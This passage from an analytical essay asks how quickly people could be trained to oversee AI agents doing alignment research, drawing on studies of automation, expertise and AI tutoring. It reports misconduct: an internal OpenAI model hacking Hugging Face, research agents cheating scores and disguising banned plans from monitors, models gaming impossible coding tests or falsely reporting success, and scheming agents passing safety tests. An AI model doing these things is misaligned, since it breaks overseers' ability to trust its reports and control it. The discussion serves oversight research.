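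A surge would be easy if this worked for overseers, but the post is mainly about communications, operations and management. Its workshops aim to make people want to join the field, so it advises organisers to cover many subjects lightly and leave out the internal disagreements. An overseer has to understand those disagreements because they affect which results to believe. A sceptical commenter thought a short introduction might be enough for an operations job, but that most people need help learning to see the world differently.

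The switch also seems hard in practice. *New talent is coming to AI safety* describes 13 people, with an average of 15 years' experience in fields such as technology, law and policy, who called entering AI safety the most complicated career transition they had made. The group is small, and some of the difficulty may be in finding a job rather than learning the subject. *Announcing Lateral Workshop for experienced professionals*, which advertised a three-day event in Berkeley, also says that such people rarely lack relevant skills but struggle to make the move. If the obstacle is mostly introductions and job offers, money could remove it fairly quickly. The workshop also sought specialists in cybersecurity and verification, whose experience is closer to an overseer's job than a debater's experience is.

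Cotra's own career suggests that people can change jobs quickly when they already know the subject. In 2022 the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX put hundreds of promised grants in doubt, and Open Philanthropy invited the people affected to apply for emergency funding. Cotra had never made a grant, but she told 80,000 Hours that she then made about 50 in roughly six weeks. She had already worked at the foundation for about six years, much of that time on AI, and even so she couldn't look into any of the grants very deeply. Whether people who don't know the subject could switch as quickly depends partly on how well AI tutors can teach them.

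### Recruiting after a crisis

Some people who would never leave their careers over a speculative danger might do so over a visible one. Kairos already sees some of this among its participants, and a real crisis could have a stronger effect on a much larger group. On this view, money spent persuading people today is partly wasted, because they will be convinced later without it.

One such event happened in 2026, when an internal OpenAI model hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to *AI 183 Pre Post Mortem*, OpenAI later published its account, and METR and Redwood Research contributed partial outside analyses. *A proposed strategy to attract competent, experienced talent* reports that more people have been interested in AI safety since the hack than ever before, though it gives no figures. It gives this as a reason to build ways into the field now, because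 new arrivals need somewhere to go.

Past growth also suggests that events bring in fewer researchers without active recruitment. 80,000 Hours' *AI safety fieldbuilding* attributes some of the field's growth to the arrival of advanced language models, but argues that the field probably wouldn't have grown nearly as much without active recruitment. Its main evidence is the Coefficient Giving survey of career influences, which leaves the size of recruitment's effect uncertain.

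A surge would also need a warning that comes early and that people believe, but these requirements conflict. Cotra doesn't expect high benchmark scores to alarm anybody, because models keep mastering the tests and researchers keep writing harder ones. Faster progress inside an AI company would be much clearer evidence, but it would come very late, and the company might keep it secret. Policymakers in Washington or Brussels can't justify costly decisions with rumours from San Francisco parties. Cotra thinks it would help if a well-known sceptic such as the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan looked at the data and changed his mind, but the data would have to be public.

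Funders could hesitate as well. Rob Wiblin, Cotra's interviewer, imagined a foundation delaying because it feared spending $10 billion on a false alarm, and she found this entirely plausible. If crunch time lasts 12 months, her default, and the warning convinces people three months in, nine months remain. If training takes the five to nine months that Kairos estimates for its most promising participants, the best recruits would have at most four months to be useful, and some would have none.

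## What would still need experienced people?

Four months might be plenty for some parts of an overseer's job and far too little for others. The job includes choosing questions, specifying experiments, checking that the agents ran them properly, judging whether a result on a test system is evidence about a dangerous one, and combining many results into a decision about safety. AI has improved much more at some of these tasks than at others.

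AI models are already strong researchers. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that, before their November release, the new models solved two open problems in black hole physics and designed three working electronic devices from scratch. For alignment research, the most detailed evidence is the August study *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Its agents ran on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the study probably understates what agents can do now.

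### The job, task by task

Once somebody has picked a problem, agents may choose their own directions about as well as people do. In the August study, 30 runs started from an idea written by an experienced safety researcher, and in 30 others the agents chose the direction. Both groups reached similar scores. Giving five agents five different human ideas didn't help either. In the weak-to-strong experiment, however, agents did better when people gave them different starting points. The August agents all began by surveying the literature, which may have given them enough variety without human ideas.

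In both experiments, though, people chose which failure to work on and how to score it. These agents have nothing to optimise when a failure is so new or rare that nobody has built a test for it. An experienced person might notice such a failure while reading a model's transcripts, or suspect it from the way a company trained the model. The August study suggests training an AI forecaster to predict new failures from those of earlier models, so AI may soon take over this task too.

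People contribute more to specifying experiments. The agents designed their own training methods and wrote a short paper on each one before seeing any results, but people set the rules and selected the tests. When agents optimised against a single test, their improvements didn't generalise, so the main experiments used three to five tests for each failure, plus one hidden from the agents. For jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into complying with harmful requests, the tests disguised the requests in three different ways. Somebody has to understand the failure well to know whether one trick would defeat all three disguises. The work also recurs, because old tests stop being useful as models become more capable.

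AI now does most of the checking of execution. One AI monitor read the code for each proposed method and looked for forbidden shortcuts, and another compared the code with the agent's description of it. After the runs, a third searched the full records and found cheating in 39 of 1,601. In 26 of those cases, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. In other cases, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan to get it through review.

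The true rate of cheating could be higher than measured. Claude Opus 4.8 both powered the agents and reviewed the flagged cases, so the reviewer and the agents may share blind spots. The researchers also note that these agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection. People could audit a random sample of the records, and a careful newcomer could probably learn to do that fairly quickly.

It is harder to judge whether a result on a test system applies to a dangerous one. Agents can supply some of the evidence, as their methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the ones they had practised on. In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an alignment audit, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. A weaker model improving its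 successor is close to what the plan for automated alignment research requires.

But the audit covered the same ten failures that the agent had been trying to fix, and nobody tested whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks. The researchers sensibly rejected any method that made the model better at recognising tests, but somebody still has to judge how much to infer from a good score about a future system that might recognise the test anyway. The weak-to-strong agents' best method also had an excellent score, but it did not do as well when people tried it in production.

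People also make the final decision about safety, sometimes informally. Bowkis and colleagues note that a company may rely partly on a survey of its research staff. Most of their paper is about what could go wrong as agents take over these assessments.

### How a convincing assessment could be wrong

The paper sets aside the possibility that agents sabotage the research. It argues that even agents with no hidden goals could persuade a company that a dangerous model is safe.

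Alignment researchers can't put a powerful model in a position to cause a catastrophe and see whether it does, so they have to use proxies, such as honesty tests, measurements of a model's internal activity, or experiments on weaker models. Somebody then has to judge what the results imply about how the powerful model would behave. Bowkis and colleagues class this judgement as a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that success has no clear criteria and that human judgement about it is systematically flawed. Researchers who make AI more capable have an easier time, because they can usually measure the ability they want to improve.

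Scientists in other fields also have flawed judgement, but they can usually try again. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that an aether carried light, and they gave up the idea after experiments, and later relativity theory, counted against it. A company that deploys a misaligned system because of an overoptimistic assessment may not get another chance.

Training can make the remaining mistakes harder to find. If people reward research that looks right to them, agents learn to avoid the mistakes that people notice, and the others remain. Agents may also make mistakes that no colleague would make. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Few human researchers would do this, so a reviewer might not think to look for it. Reviewers will also have far more to read, and under time pressure they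 will catch fewer mistakes.

Some of these mistakes are already common. When companies gave models impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Newer models have replaced both. These cases were easy to catch because any claim to have finished an impossible task must be false, but an overseer of alignment research rarely has such a check.

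Later, agents may use concepts that people can't follow, or rely on patterns found in enormous amounts of data. Even the most experienced reviewers could then miss an error. Agents may also invent their own measures of alignment, and a subtle flaw in one of these would carry over to all the research that optimises for it.

Even correct papers can add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each give evidence that the next agent isn't scheming but all assume the same theory of how models behave. Anyone who treats the papers as independent will be much too confident. Automated research makes this more likely because copies of one agent share their training and therefore many of their errors, though human reviewers also share biases.

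The effect can be large. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an overseer initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a new agent is scheming. Ten papers then each report a test that the agent passed. An honest agent always passes, while a scheming agent has a 50% chance of passing each test. If the tests are independent, a scheming agent has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing all ten. By Bayes' rule, the probability of scheming falls to (0.2 × 1/1,024) ÷ (0.2 × 1/1,024 + 0.8), or about 0.02%.

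Now suppose that all ten tests work only if the agent can't recognise a test, and that this assumption has a 10% chance of being false. If it is false, a scheming agent passes all ten. Allowing for that chance, the probability that the agent is scheming is about 2.5%, a hundred times higher, even though none of the papers contains a mistake.

| Evidence | Chance that a scheming agent would pass every test | Chance that this agent is scheming |
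|---|---|---|
| Ten independent papers | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Ten papers with a shared assumption that has a 10% chance of being false | 10.1% | 2.5% |
| A hundred papers with the same assumption | 10.0% | 2.4% |
| Ten papers, after a study cuts the chance that the assumption is false to 1% | 1.1% | 0.3% |

One good study of the assumption cuts the estimate to about a ninth, while ninety more papers of the same kind barely change it. An overseer is therefore valuable if they can see what all the papers take for granted and send the agents to test it. Agents could help look for shared assumptions, but they may well make the same assumptions.

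Bowkis and colleagues think that selecting and training judges carefully would help but probably wouldn't be enough, because human judgement has limits that training can't remove. They have more hope for training agents on easier tasks, from which good judgement might carry over to harder ones, and for scalable oversight, which would break hard judgements into parts that people can check. Neither is ready, and existing forms of scalable oversight don't deal well with correlated evidence. The paper gives good reasons to expect undetected errors but doesn't estimate how often they would occur, so a company would need experiments to find out.

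### Empirical and conceptual research

Carlsmith is more optimistic, mainly because he thinks people can evaluate much of alignment research quite well. The easiest work to evaluate is what he calls "number-go-up", which is judged only by whether a score improved. Next comes "normal science", such as biology or physics, where people have to interpret experiments but can test their interpretations with more experiments. He includes mathematics here because mathematicians can check proofs reliably. Conceptual research is the hardest to evaluate because people can only think and argue about it. His main examples are philosophy and forecasts of the distant future.

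He sorts research by how people can evaluate it rather than by how much thought it requires. Relativity was a huge conceptual advance, but it doesn't count as conceptual research in his sense because physicists could test it. Much alignment research is also empirical. For instance, when researchers found that training a model to write insecure code made it misaligned in other ways, others could repeat the experiment and try variations. Work on threat models or the nature of agency often can't be tested this way before somebody has to act on it.

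People have a good record of evaluating empirical science, and Carlsmith thinks alignment researchers are in a better position than most scientists. They can examine a model's behaviour and internal workings as often as they like, at computer speed, and often with less computing power than capabilities research needs. Companies also have strong commercial reasons to solve similar evaluation problems in other fields. Automated empirical research could then improve methods for evaluating conceptual work. Agents could run thousands of experiments on scalable oversight, or on how models generalise from tasks people can check to tasks they can't.

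He is cautiously optimistic that people can build a trustworthy AI researcher mostly through the kind of empirical work they already do. But he admits that the case for trusting it would still be partly conceptual, because somebody has to combine many kinds of evidence into an estimate of risk. Experienced people therefore seem most useful near the end of the process, and an agent's skill at running experiments is weak evidence that it could replace them there.

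A commenter on Carlsmith's essay argued that even normal science depends more on conceptual judgement than he allows. The commenter had found two figures for how long cells take to reabsorb certain brain chemicals, about one millisecond and about ten. Repeating the experiments would have confirmed both. The commenter thought one figure rested on a false assumption, because the chemical leaves the gap between cells before the cells reabsorb it. Carlsmith replied that once an AI suggested this explanation, people could probably test it.

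The commenter's more troubling answer was that a person can usually check an AI's claim that an analysis is missing something, but can't check its claim that nothing is missing. This is a good reason to want reviewers who can spot omissions unprompted. A human expert's assurance has the same weakness, but an expert at least has a record of past judgements that others can examine.

### A theorem and an enzyme

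Two announcements from autumn 2026 show how much the need for experts depends on how the work can be checked. In September, Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* presented the first complete computer-checked proof of the theorem, which Andrew Wiles had proved on paper in 1995. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days. People's only mathematical input was occasional high-level instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng, such as which part to finish soon.

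In November the agents proved the theorem again without anybody steering them. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin, 2026) describes 1,000 agents that finished in 28.7 hours with a proof one-seventh as long. But much of the expert guidance was already in their instructions. Anthropic gave them 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with a one-sentence sketch of the route, the necessary definitions and 47 results from the September proof.

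The September result suggests that one expert can direct a very large project when a computer can check the work. Both teams also followed a route that mathematicians already understood. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London with a five-year grant to do the same job, was impressed by the achievement. But according to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he also said that we learn nothing about mathematics from it.

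The checking works because the proof is in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies every step. A false step fails, however convincing it looks and whoever wrote it. A separate program confirmed that the agents had proved the right statement. Readers can therefore trust the result without going through 13 million lines of code. By contrast, human reviewers spent two months on Wiles's original attempt in 1993 before a question from one of them exposed a serious gap, which Wiles then took about a year to repair.

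Alignment has no agreed formal definition of a safe model, so no program can confirm that researchers have shown the right thing. An overseer with ten alignment papers must also work out how the uncertainties in their results overlap. Lean doesn't have this problem when it builds a proof from 29,500 smaller theorems, because each theorem is true and combining them loses no certainty.

The second announcement, Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026), reported that agents with "only high-level direction from our scientists" had found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial system behind modern gene editing. Nobody yet knows what the new system does. Hunt's *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reported that Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, doubted that Claude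 had made the discovery independently.

Mestre had studied the system for four years. According to Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* (2026), his team often used Claude and gave it important findings along the way. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reported that Mestre said the new finding matched his team's work. He suspects Claude's discovery drew on that work.

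The discovery itself is hard to interpret. If the agents worked independently, they found something that a specialist had studied for four years, which would suggest that fewer experts are needed. If they drew on what the Copenhagen team had told Claude, the specialists mattered a lot. In either case, a specialist had to point out how closely the finding matched earlier work.

Biologists can test a protein design directly, although the tests take weeks. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, outside laboratories made and tested proteins that Claude had designed to attach to 15 targets, and found ones that worked for 14. But overseers may have to judge whether a powerful model is safe before any equivalent test is possible.

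### Whether institutions matter more than intelligence

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* argues that structural barriers limit automated alignment research more than intelligence does. It replies to what it calls the "big" version of the case for automation, according to which the productivity of alignment research depends mainly on how capable the AI is, so safety research will speed up as the danger grows.

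The work on the theorem partly supports the paper. Anthropic's first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that recorded how the parts of the proof fitted together. For the later experiment, Martin reports that engineers had to stop or restart more than half of the runs with 100 agents on one machine because the machine ran out of memory or other resources. In alignment research, removing the agents' shared forum or their literature survey seemed to lower their scores on sycophancy (flattering users or giving in to their mistaken beliefs), though the August study tried each change only once.

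Yet engineers overcame the obstacles to the proof fairly quickly, and the newer model managed with a general-purpose database instead of the specialised platform. Intelligence can evidently make up for some missing organisation. It seems less likely to help with disagreements over who may halt a deployment or how much evidence a company should require. If these disagreements are the bottlenecks, it is worth training some people early to design review procedures and get a company to follow them, because the reviewers a late surge could supply would need a procedure to join.

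### Who catches the mistakes?

A surge depends on newcomers being able to find errors in AI research with help from AI. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing this on problems that an expert can judge easily but a novice can't. The expert provides the right answer, and researchers measure how much different kinds of AI assistance improve the novice's judgement. They also propose an exercise in which one team has an agent hide errors in a collection of research papers and a second team tries to find them with AI help.

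Carlsmith suggests similar experiments. Physicists who don't know string theory could try to reproduce recent results with the help of an AI that hasn't seen them. Researchers could also write subtly bad philosophical arguments, find people who miss the flaws, and see whether AI assistance helps those people spot them. He suspects these methods have limits, and finds it hard to imagine them enabling ordinary online workers to evaluate new research in string theory. A surge would need to test recruits from other technical fields, who would start from a much better position.

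Experience gives people less of an advantage at inventing methods than one might expect. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, the 28 human researchers had an average of two and a half years' experience in AI safety, and each had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures that people tried, after about six hours on average. The comparison favoured the agents, because the people couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. But the agents cost about $4 an hour and the people $150, so hiring experienced researchers just to suggest methods looks like poor value. If experience is worth paying for, the reason is probably judgement, which this study didn't measure.

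Another commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested why judgement might matter so much. In sciences like biology, some people work out what is going on from indirect evidence, long before the proof is overwhelming. They then gather more direct evidence until everyone else has to agree. During crunch time, overseers may have to act when they have only indirect evidence, so they would need to be people who can draw the right conclusions from it.

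Such people are also hard to identify in advance. The commenter added that in fields without decisive tests, bad ideas survive and nobody can agree on who has poor judgement, so people with poor judgement rise and hire others like themselves. A company that waited until crunch time to choose its overseers could judge candidates by little except their confidence and credentials. Starting earlier would let it record candidates' predictions about experiments and see whose were right.

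## How long does it take to become a competent overseer?

Nobody has measured how long it takes to train an overseer, because hardly anyone has done the job yet, but the time needed to learn each part of the job is easier to estimate. An overseer has to know how AI models work, run experiments and notice when they go wrong, and choose and judge research well. They also need a track record that gives colleagues reason to trust them. A good programmer can learn the basics in a few months. Good judgment about research appears to take years to develop, though the evidence is thin.

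### From the basics to a track record

Neel Nanda leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, which studies what happens inside AI models. He advises newcomers who can already program to spend at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on small throwaway projects before they work up to full ones. He considers his field unusually easy to learn alone, and an overseer also needs to know about other fields. One to three months therefore seems a fairer range for technical knowledge, though the upper end is a guess.

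Learning to run experiments well takes longer. After interviewing people across the field in 2024, MATS concluded that even strong technical people from elsewhere could need six months or more of retraining. MATS fellows who take the extension train for nine to fifteen months, so six to fifteen months is a reasonable range. Some of that time is for learning engineering. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that, without a job at a technology company, it is hard to learn to work in a codebase built by hundreds of people. Overseers may need less of this skill than earlier researchers did, because agents can do more of the coding.

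Research taste is slow to develop because researchers get little feedback on it. They usually find out within minutes or hours whether their code works, but it can take months to find out whether a project was worth choosing. Somebody who learned the outcome of one choice every three months would see only twelve outcomes in three years. A mentor can speed this up. Nanda suggests that trainees predict their mentor's advice before asking for it, and work out why whenever they get it wrong.

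Automation could also speed up an overseer's training. A trainee directing agents like those in the weak-to-strong experiment could see the results of far more choices than a doctoral student does. This would help only where a score shows which ideas worked.

The traditional way to acquire research taste is a doctorate, which Nanda says takes five years. That figure is an imperfect guide because it depends on what universities require as well as how fast people learn. Nanda himself has only an undergraduate degree, and joked that skipping the PhD was the most important reason he achieved so much so early. Two to five years is a plausible range for someone with no research experience, but the evidence for it is little more than the usual length of a doctorate and a few people's careers.

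Kidd said in The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community* that people who want jobs in the field need a good piece of finished work, such as a paper, and references from people employers trust. A MATS fellow can get both in about a year. But a paper mainly shows that someone can do research, and an overseer's colleagues need to know whether the overseer is usually right about other people's research.

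A company could test this by asking candidates to predict which of two methods will do better, but the test could take months or even more than a year. Suppose only 5% of people who are purely guessing should pass, and a good candidate should have an 80% chance of passing. If a good candidate is right 70% of the time, the test needs about 37 predictions, which would take a little over four months at two a week. If a good candidate is right 60% of the time, it needs about 160, which would take about a year and a half. Agents that produced results faster would shorten the test, as long as the predictions were about different things.

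### Three kinds of researcher

Overseers will do different kinds of work, and some kinds will take longer to train for than others. MATS distinguishes three types of researcher. Kidd told The Cognitive Revolution that MATS derived these types from interviews with 31 research leaders and hiring managers. A Connector links theoretical arguments about AI safety to experiments, often by starting a new line of research. An Iterator advances an existing line of research by running experiments and using each result to design the next experiment. An Amplifier manages people and projects so that a team can grow.

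MATS found Iterators fairly straightforward to train. They need technical ability, a problem to work on and colleagues to learn from, and they can be useful while they are still learning. Amplifiers can learn to manage people in almost any industry and then pick up the context of alignment research. 80,000 Hours points out that those who run training programmes get fast feedback, because they can survey participants and improve the next round. An experienced manager might need only a few months to become useful, though that is a guess.

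Connectors take much longer to train. They improve mainly by arguing with experts, who have little time for it, and they may produce little of value along the way. Even identifying a promising connector usually takes several experts and weeks of conversation. MATS doesn't estimate how many years the training takes. Three to five years would be in line with a doctorate, but that is also a guess.

An overseer who audits agents' experiments is doing an Iterator's work, and one who organises the reviews is doing an Amplifier's. Noticing that ten papers all depend on the same doubtful assumption is closer to a Connector's work. If these comparisons are right, the overseers who would be hardest for a company to replace are also the slowest to train, which is a problem for surge training.

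The company might not need many Connectors. A typical request in the interviews was for 50 Iterators, 10 Amplifiers to manage them, and one or two Connectors. One reader objected that asking organisations how many Connectors they want is like asking a company how many chief executives it wants, since most organisations already had a founder in that role. The interviews also took place before agents could run experiments unaided. Kidd now expects Amplifiers to become the most sought-after type within a year or two, as AI takes over more of the technical work.

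### How much practice explains

The case for training people early assumes that practice will make them better judges. The best-known research on practice is a 1993 study of violinists and pianists by the psychologist K. Anders Ericsson and his colleagues. The most accomplished musicians reported an average of about 10,000 hours of solitary practice by early adulthood, thousands more than the less accomplished. Ericsson's team argued that practice could largely explain differences in how well people eventually performed.

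Later research suggests that this claim was too strong. *Is the Deliberate Practice View Defensible?* (Hambrick, Macnamara and Oswald, 2020) describes a meta-analysis of 88 studies in which practice explained 14% of the differences in performance between people. The figure was 24% for games, 5% for education and 1% for professions. The figure for professions is weak evidence about scientists, because the professionals included insurance agents and football officials, as *Reproducibility in Psychological Science* points out.

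In *Deliberate Practice and Proposed Limits on the Effects of Practice*, Ericsson and Kyle Harwell objected that the meta-analysis had counted too many activities as practice, and they kept only 14 of its 88 studies. After they corrected for measurement error, practice explained 61% of the differences. Hambrick and colleagues reply that this correction assumes people report their practice less reliably than Ericsson had previously said they do. With his earlier figures, the share falls to about 46 to 52%. Ericsson had a good answer in *Given that the detailed original criteria for deliberate practice have not changed*, where he pointed out that two of his critics had co-written a study in which practice-related variables accounted for over half of the variation in chess players' peak ratings.

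Practice evidently matters a lot in some fields, but people differ widely in how much they need. In one study of chess players, reaching master level took between 3,016 and 23,608 hours of practice. At 2,000 hours a year, that is about a year and a half for the fastest player and almost twelve years for the slowest. Even the fastest needed substantial training, and these differences between people don't measure how much any one person improves with practice.

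The amount of practice may also be a weaker guide to skill among people who are already very good. *The role of deliberate practice in expert performance* describes research in which the amount of practice helped explain differences among club and regional athletes, but didn't reliably distinguish national athletes from Olympic ones. If alignment research is like sport in this respect, a company choosing between two senior overseers should give little weight to which has been in the field longer.

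### When experience produces good judgement

Practice only helps if it teaches the right lessons. Daniel Kahneman, who had shown that experts' intuitions were flawed, and Gary Klein, who had studied firefighters with excellent intuitions, set out to map their disagreement and found that they mostly agreed. In *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), they concluded that people develop reliable intuition when their environment is regular enough to offer clues to what will happen and they have enough practice, with quick and clear feedback, to learn those clues. Confidence is a poor guide to whether someone has met these conditions.

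Fire commanders and nurses in neonatal intensive care often meet these conditions. Some nurses could tell that a baby had a dangerous infection before the blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Long-range political forecasting fails the first condition. The psychologist Philip Tetlock followed experts' forecasts for years and found them no more accurate than those of untrained newspaper readers.

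Some of an overseer's tasks meet the conditions. Someone who checks whether an agent ran an experiment correctly can usually rerun it and find out the same day. Choosing research directions is harder, because the feedback is slow and luck plays a part. Judging whether a future system would try to take power is more like the forecasts Tetlock studied, and there are no past cases to practise on.

Feedback may sometimes mislead people. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who believed he could sense which patients would soon develop typhoid. He examined their tongues without washing his hands, so he infected them and his predictions came true. An overseer could be misled in a similar way. If a model hides its faults well, every clean test result will confirm the overseer's belief that the tests work, and ten years of such results would only make the overseer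 more confident.

Expertise in one task may not carry over to another, even within a single job. Auditors can be good with hard data such as unpaid invoices but much worse at noticing signs of fraud. An overseer might similarly become expert at finding ordinary mistakes in experiments but remain poor at detecting deception. People also tend to become more passive and less vigilant when they supervise automated systems, so years of overseeing agents could make an overseer worse.

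Wen, Si and colleagues (2025) tested AI researchers' intuitions directly in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, asking 25 researchers to predict which of two published ideas had performed better. The researchers averaged about 19 papers each, and most had published on the topic they were judging. Panels of five voted on 45 pairs of ideas and got 22 right, which is no better than guessing. A version of GPT-4.1 trained on 6,000 earlier comparisons and able to look up older papers got 29 right. Without the training, leading models of the time also did no better than chance.

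This finding counts against the idea that publishing papers gives people good taste. But 45 pairs is a small sample, and the experts' true accuracy could plausibly be a little above 60%. They were also predicting benchmark scores from short summaries, while an overseer usually has to decide whether to believe a result, which is harder to test.

The trained model was right on 77% of the full set of 1,585 pairs, which suggests that the clues exist. The researchers may have done badly because almost nobody sees thousands of comparisons with the answers. Kahneman and Klein's work also supports the other possibility, that the clues are so weak that only a machine can use them consistently enough to benefit.

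An inexpensive experiment could help decide between these explanations. The experts took about nine minutes over each pair, so a trainee could work through all 1,585 in roughly 240 hours, or six weeks, checking the answer after each one. Researchers could then test the trainee on new pairs. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) has since added 288 ideas with measured results that could also be used. If trainees improved a lot, at least one part of taste would take weeks to learn instead of years.

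Interviewing experts about their past judgments is another possible shortcut. Researchers asked the neonatal nurses about particular cases, identified the signs they had responded to, and used those signs to teach new nurses. Some of the signs weren't yet in the medical literature. Someone could interview experienced alignment researchers in the same way about times when they distrusted a result and turned out to be right. It would be sensible to do this before crunch time, when those researchers will be busy.

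### People who got there quickly

Some people have reached senior positions much faster than the estimates for taste would suggest. Nanda was 26 when he spoke to 80,000 Hours in 2025, and had worked on interpretability for about four years. He had joined DeepMind expecting to be an individual researcher, but took over the team when its leader stepped down a few months later. *Neel Nanda on mechanistic interpretability, superposition and grokking* (2023) shows that he was at DeepMind by September 2023, so he probably became a team leader two to three years after entering the field. By the 2025 interview, he had also mentored about 50 people.

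Kidd was even quicker, in an Amplifier's role. He took part in the MATS pilot, joined the staff immediately afterwards, and has led strategy there since mid-2022. He names other alumni who now lead research organisations, such as Hobbhahn and Jesse Hoogland of Timaeus, but doesn't say how long it took them.

These cases show that a few people can take on senior work within about three years, but not how long a typical recruit would take, because people who don't reach senior roles are rarely interviewed about it. Nanda mostly credits luck. He points out that in a small, fast-growing field, someone can become one of the most experienced people very quickly without being especially good. The same would happen in a surge, when a company might call somebody senior after six months because everyone else was newer.

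Kidd says fellows who already have research experience do much better on average at MATS than those with less, and he thinks many people should stay in academia and finish a PhD. Only about 15% of fellows already have a PhD, however, and the median fellow is 27. MATS thinks most people need years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully, so it tries to pick applicants who are most of the way there. Some of its alumni's fast progress therefore happened before they arrived.

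Nanda warns that research taste often transfers poorly between fields, and that researchers can bring bad habits with them. He trained as a mathematician and had to get used to rarely being certain of anything. A biologist who has spent ten years looking for flaws in experiments would probably adapt more easily than a mathematician, but there doesn't seem to be good data on this.

### Two timelines

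The table adds up how long two hypothetical people starting in January 2027 might need before they could judge results in one area of alignment research without close supervision. One is a new graduate who can program but has never done research. The other can also program and has run experiments in a related science for ten years.

| Stage | New graduate | Experienced scientist | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
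| Technical knowledge | 1–3 months | 1–3 months | Nanda's advice; upper end is a guess |
| Learning to run alignment experiments | 9–15 months | 6 months | Length of a MATS fellowship with extension; MATS's minimum for retraining |
| Supervised work to develop taste and build a record | 18–30 months | 2–12 months | Guesses, informed by Nanda's career, the length of a PhD and the prediction test |
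| Total | 28–48 months | 9–21 months | Sum of the above |

The graduate would be ready between May 2029 and January 2031. This assumes that they get into a fellowship on the first attempt, which most applicants don't, and never have to wait between stages. By OpenAI's target date of March 2028, they would probably be finishing the extension or have just started a first job. They could already do useful work, such as auditing agents' records or repeating suspicious experiments, but someone else would need to interpret the results.

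The scientist would be ready between October 2027 and October 2028. They record predictions while they retrain, so they finish with eight to eighteen months of predictions. That is enough for the prediction test described above if they take the full eighteen months and are right at least 60% of the time, or if they finish early and are right 70% of the time. The estimate depends heavily on the assumption that ten years of judging experiments in one science gives someone most of the taste they need in another. If it gives them only half, they could easily need another year.

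Neither person would have learned to judge whether a system far more capable than today's is safe, because nobody can yet get feedback on such judgments. For the rest of the job, the difference between them means that a company that expects to need overseers in March 2028 would have to recruit almost entirely from people who are already good scientists. Even the fastest of them would have to start by June 2027.

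## Can AI tutoring shorten the training?

If AI tutors could teach people much faster than mentors do, a company that wants overseers by March 2028 could start training them later than June 2027. Nobody seems to have tested an AI tutor on alignment research, but there are good trials in other subjects. *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (2026), a Stanford review by Walker, Fesler and colleagues for the AI Hub for Education, drew on a collection of 1,686 papers and found only 52 that could credibly test cause and effect. It concluded that AI is more likely to help students learn when it explains new material than when it produces work for them, though neither use helps consistently. In *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?*, Schwartz (2026) reported for Education Week that almost every promising use came with caveats.

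The individual trials are more informative than studies that pool many results, which look more positive but are a poor guide. *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings* (Barshay, 2026) describes an audit that found serious flaws in the pooled studies that peer reviewers had missed.

### What the trials found

The most impressive result comes from a Harvard physics course in autumn 2023. Greg Kestin and colleagues, who published the trial in 2025, randomly assigned fewer than 200 students to learn a topic either in class or in their rooms with an AI tutor, then swapped the groups for the next topic. According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, students learned more than twice as much with the tutor. The comparison was demanding, because Kestin's classes consist largely of solving problems in groups with feedback from the lecturer. But students took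 the tests at the end of each session, so the trial doesn't show how much they remembered later.

Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) found less encouraging results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*, a study of nearly 1,000 secondary-school maths students in Turkey. Some students practised with an ordinary chatbot based on GPT-4, some with a tutor version that gave hints but not answers, and the rest without AI. Compared with the group that had no AI, practice grades were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the tutor. But when all the students later took an exam without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than the group that had practised without it. Those who had used the tutor did no better than that group, according to KQED.

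Adults with years of experience can have the same trouble. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half had an AI assistant that could write the full solution, but it didn't make them significantly faster. On a quiz without AI immediately afterwards, those who had used the assistant averaged 50% and the others 67%, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works. The difference was 0.74 standard deviations overall and was largest on questions about finding errors in code, which is worrying because overseers will have to find errors in AI's work.

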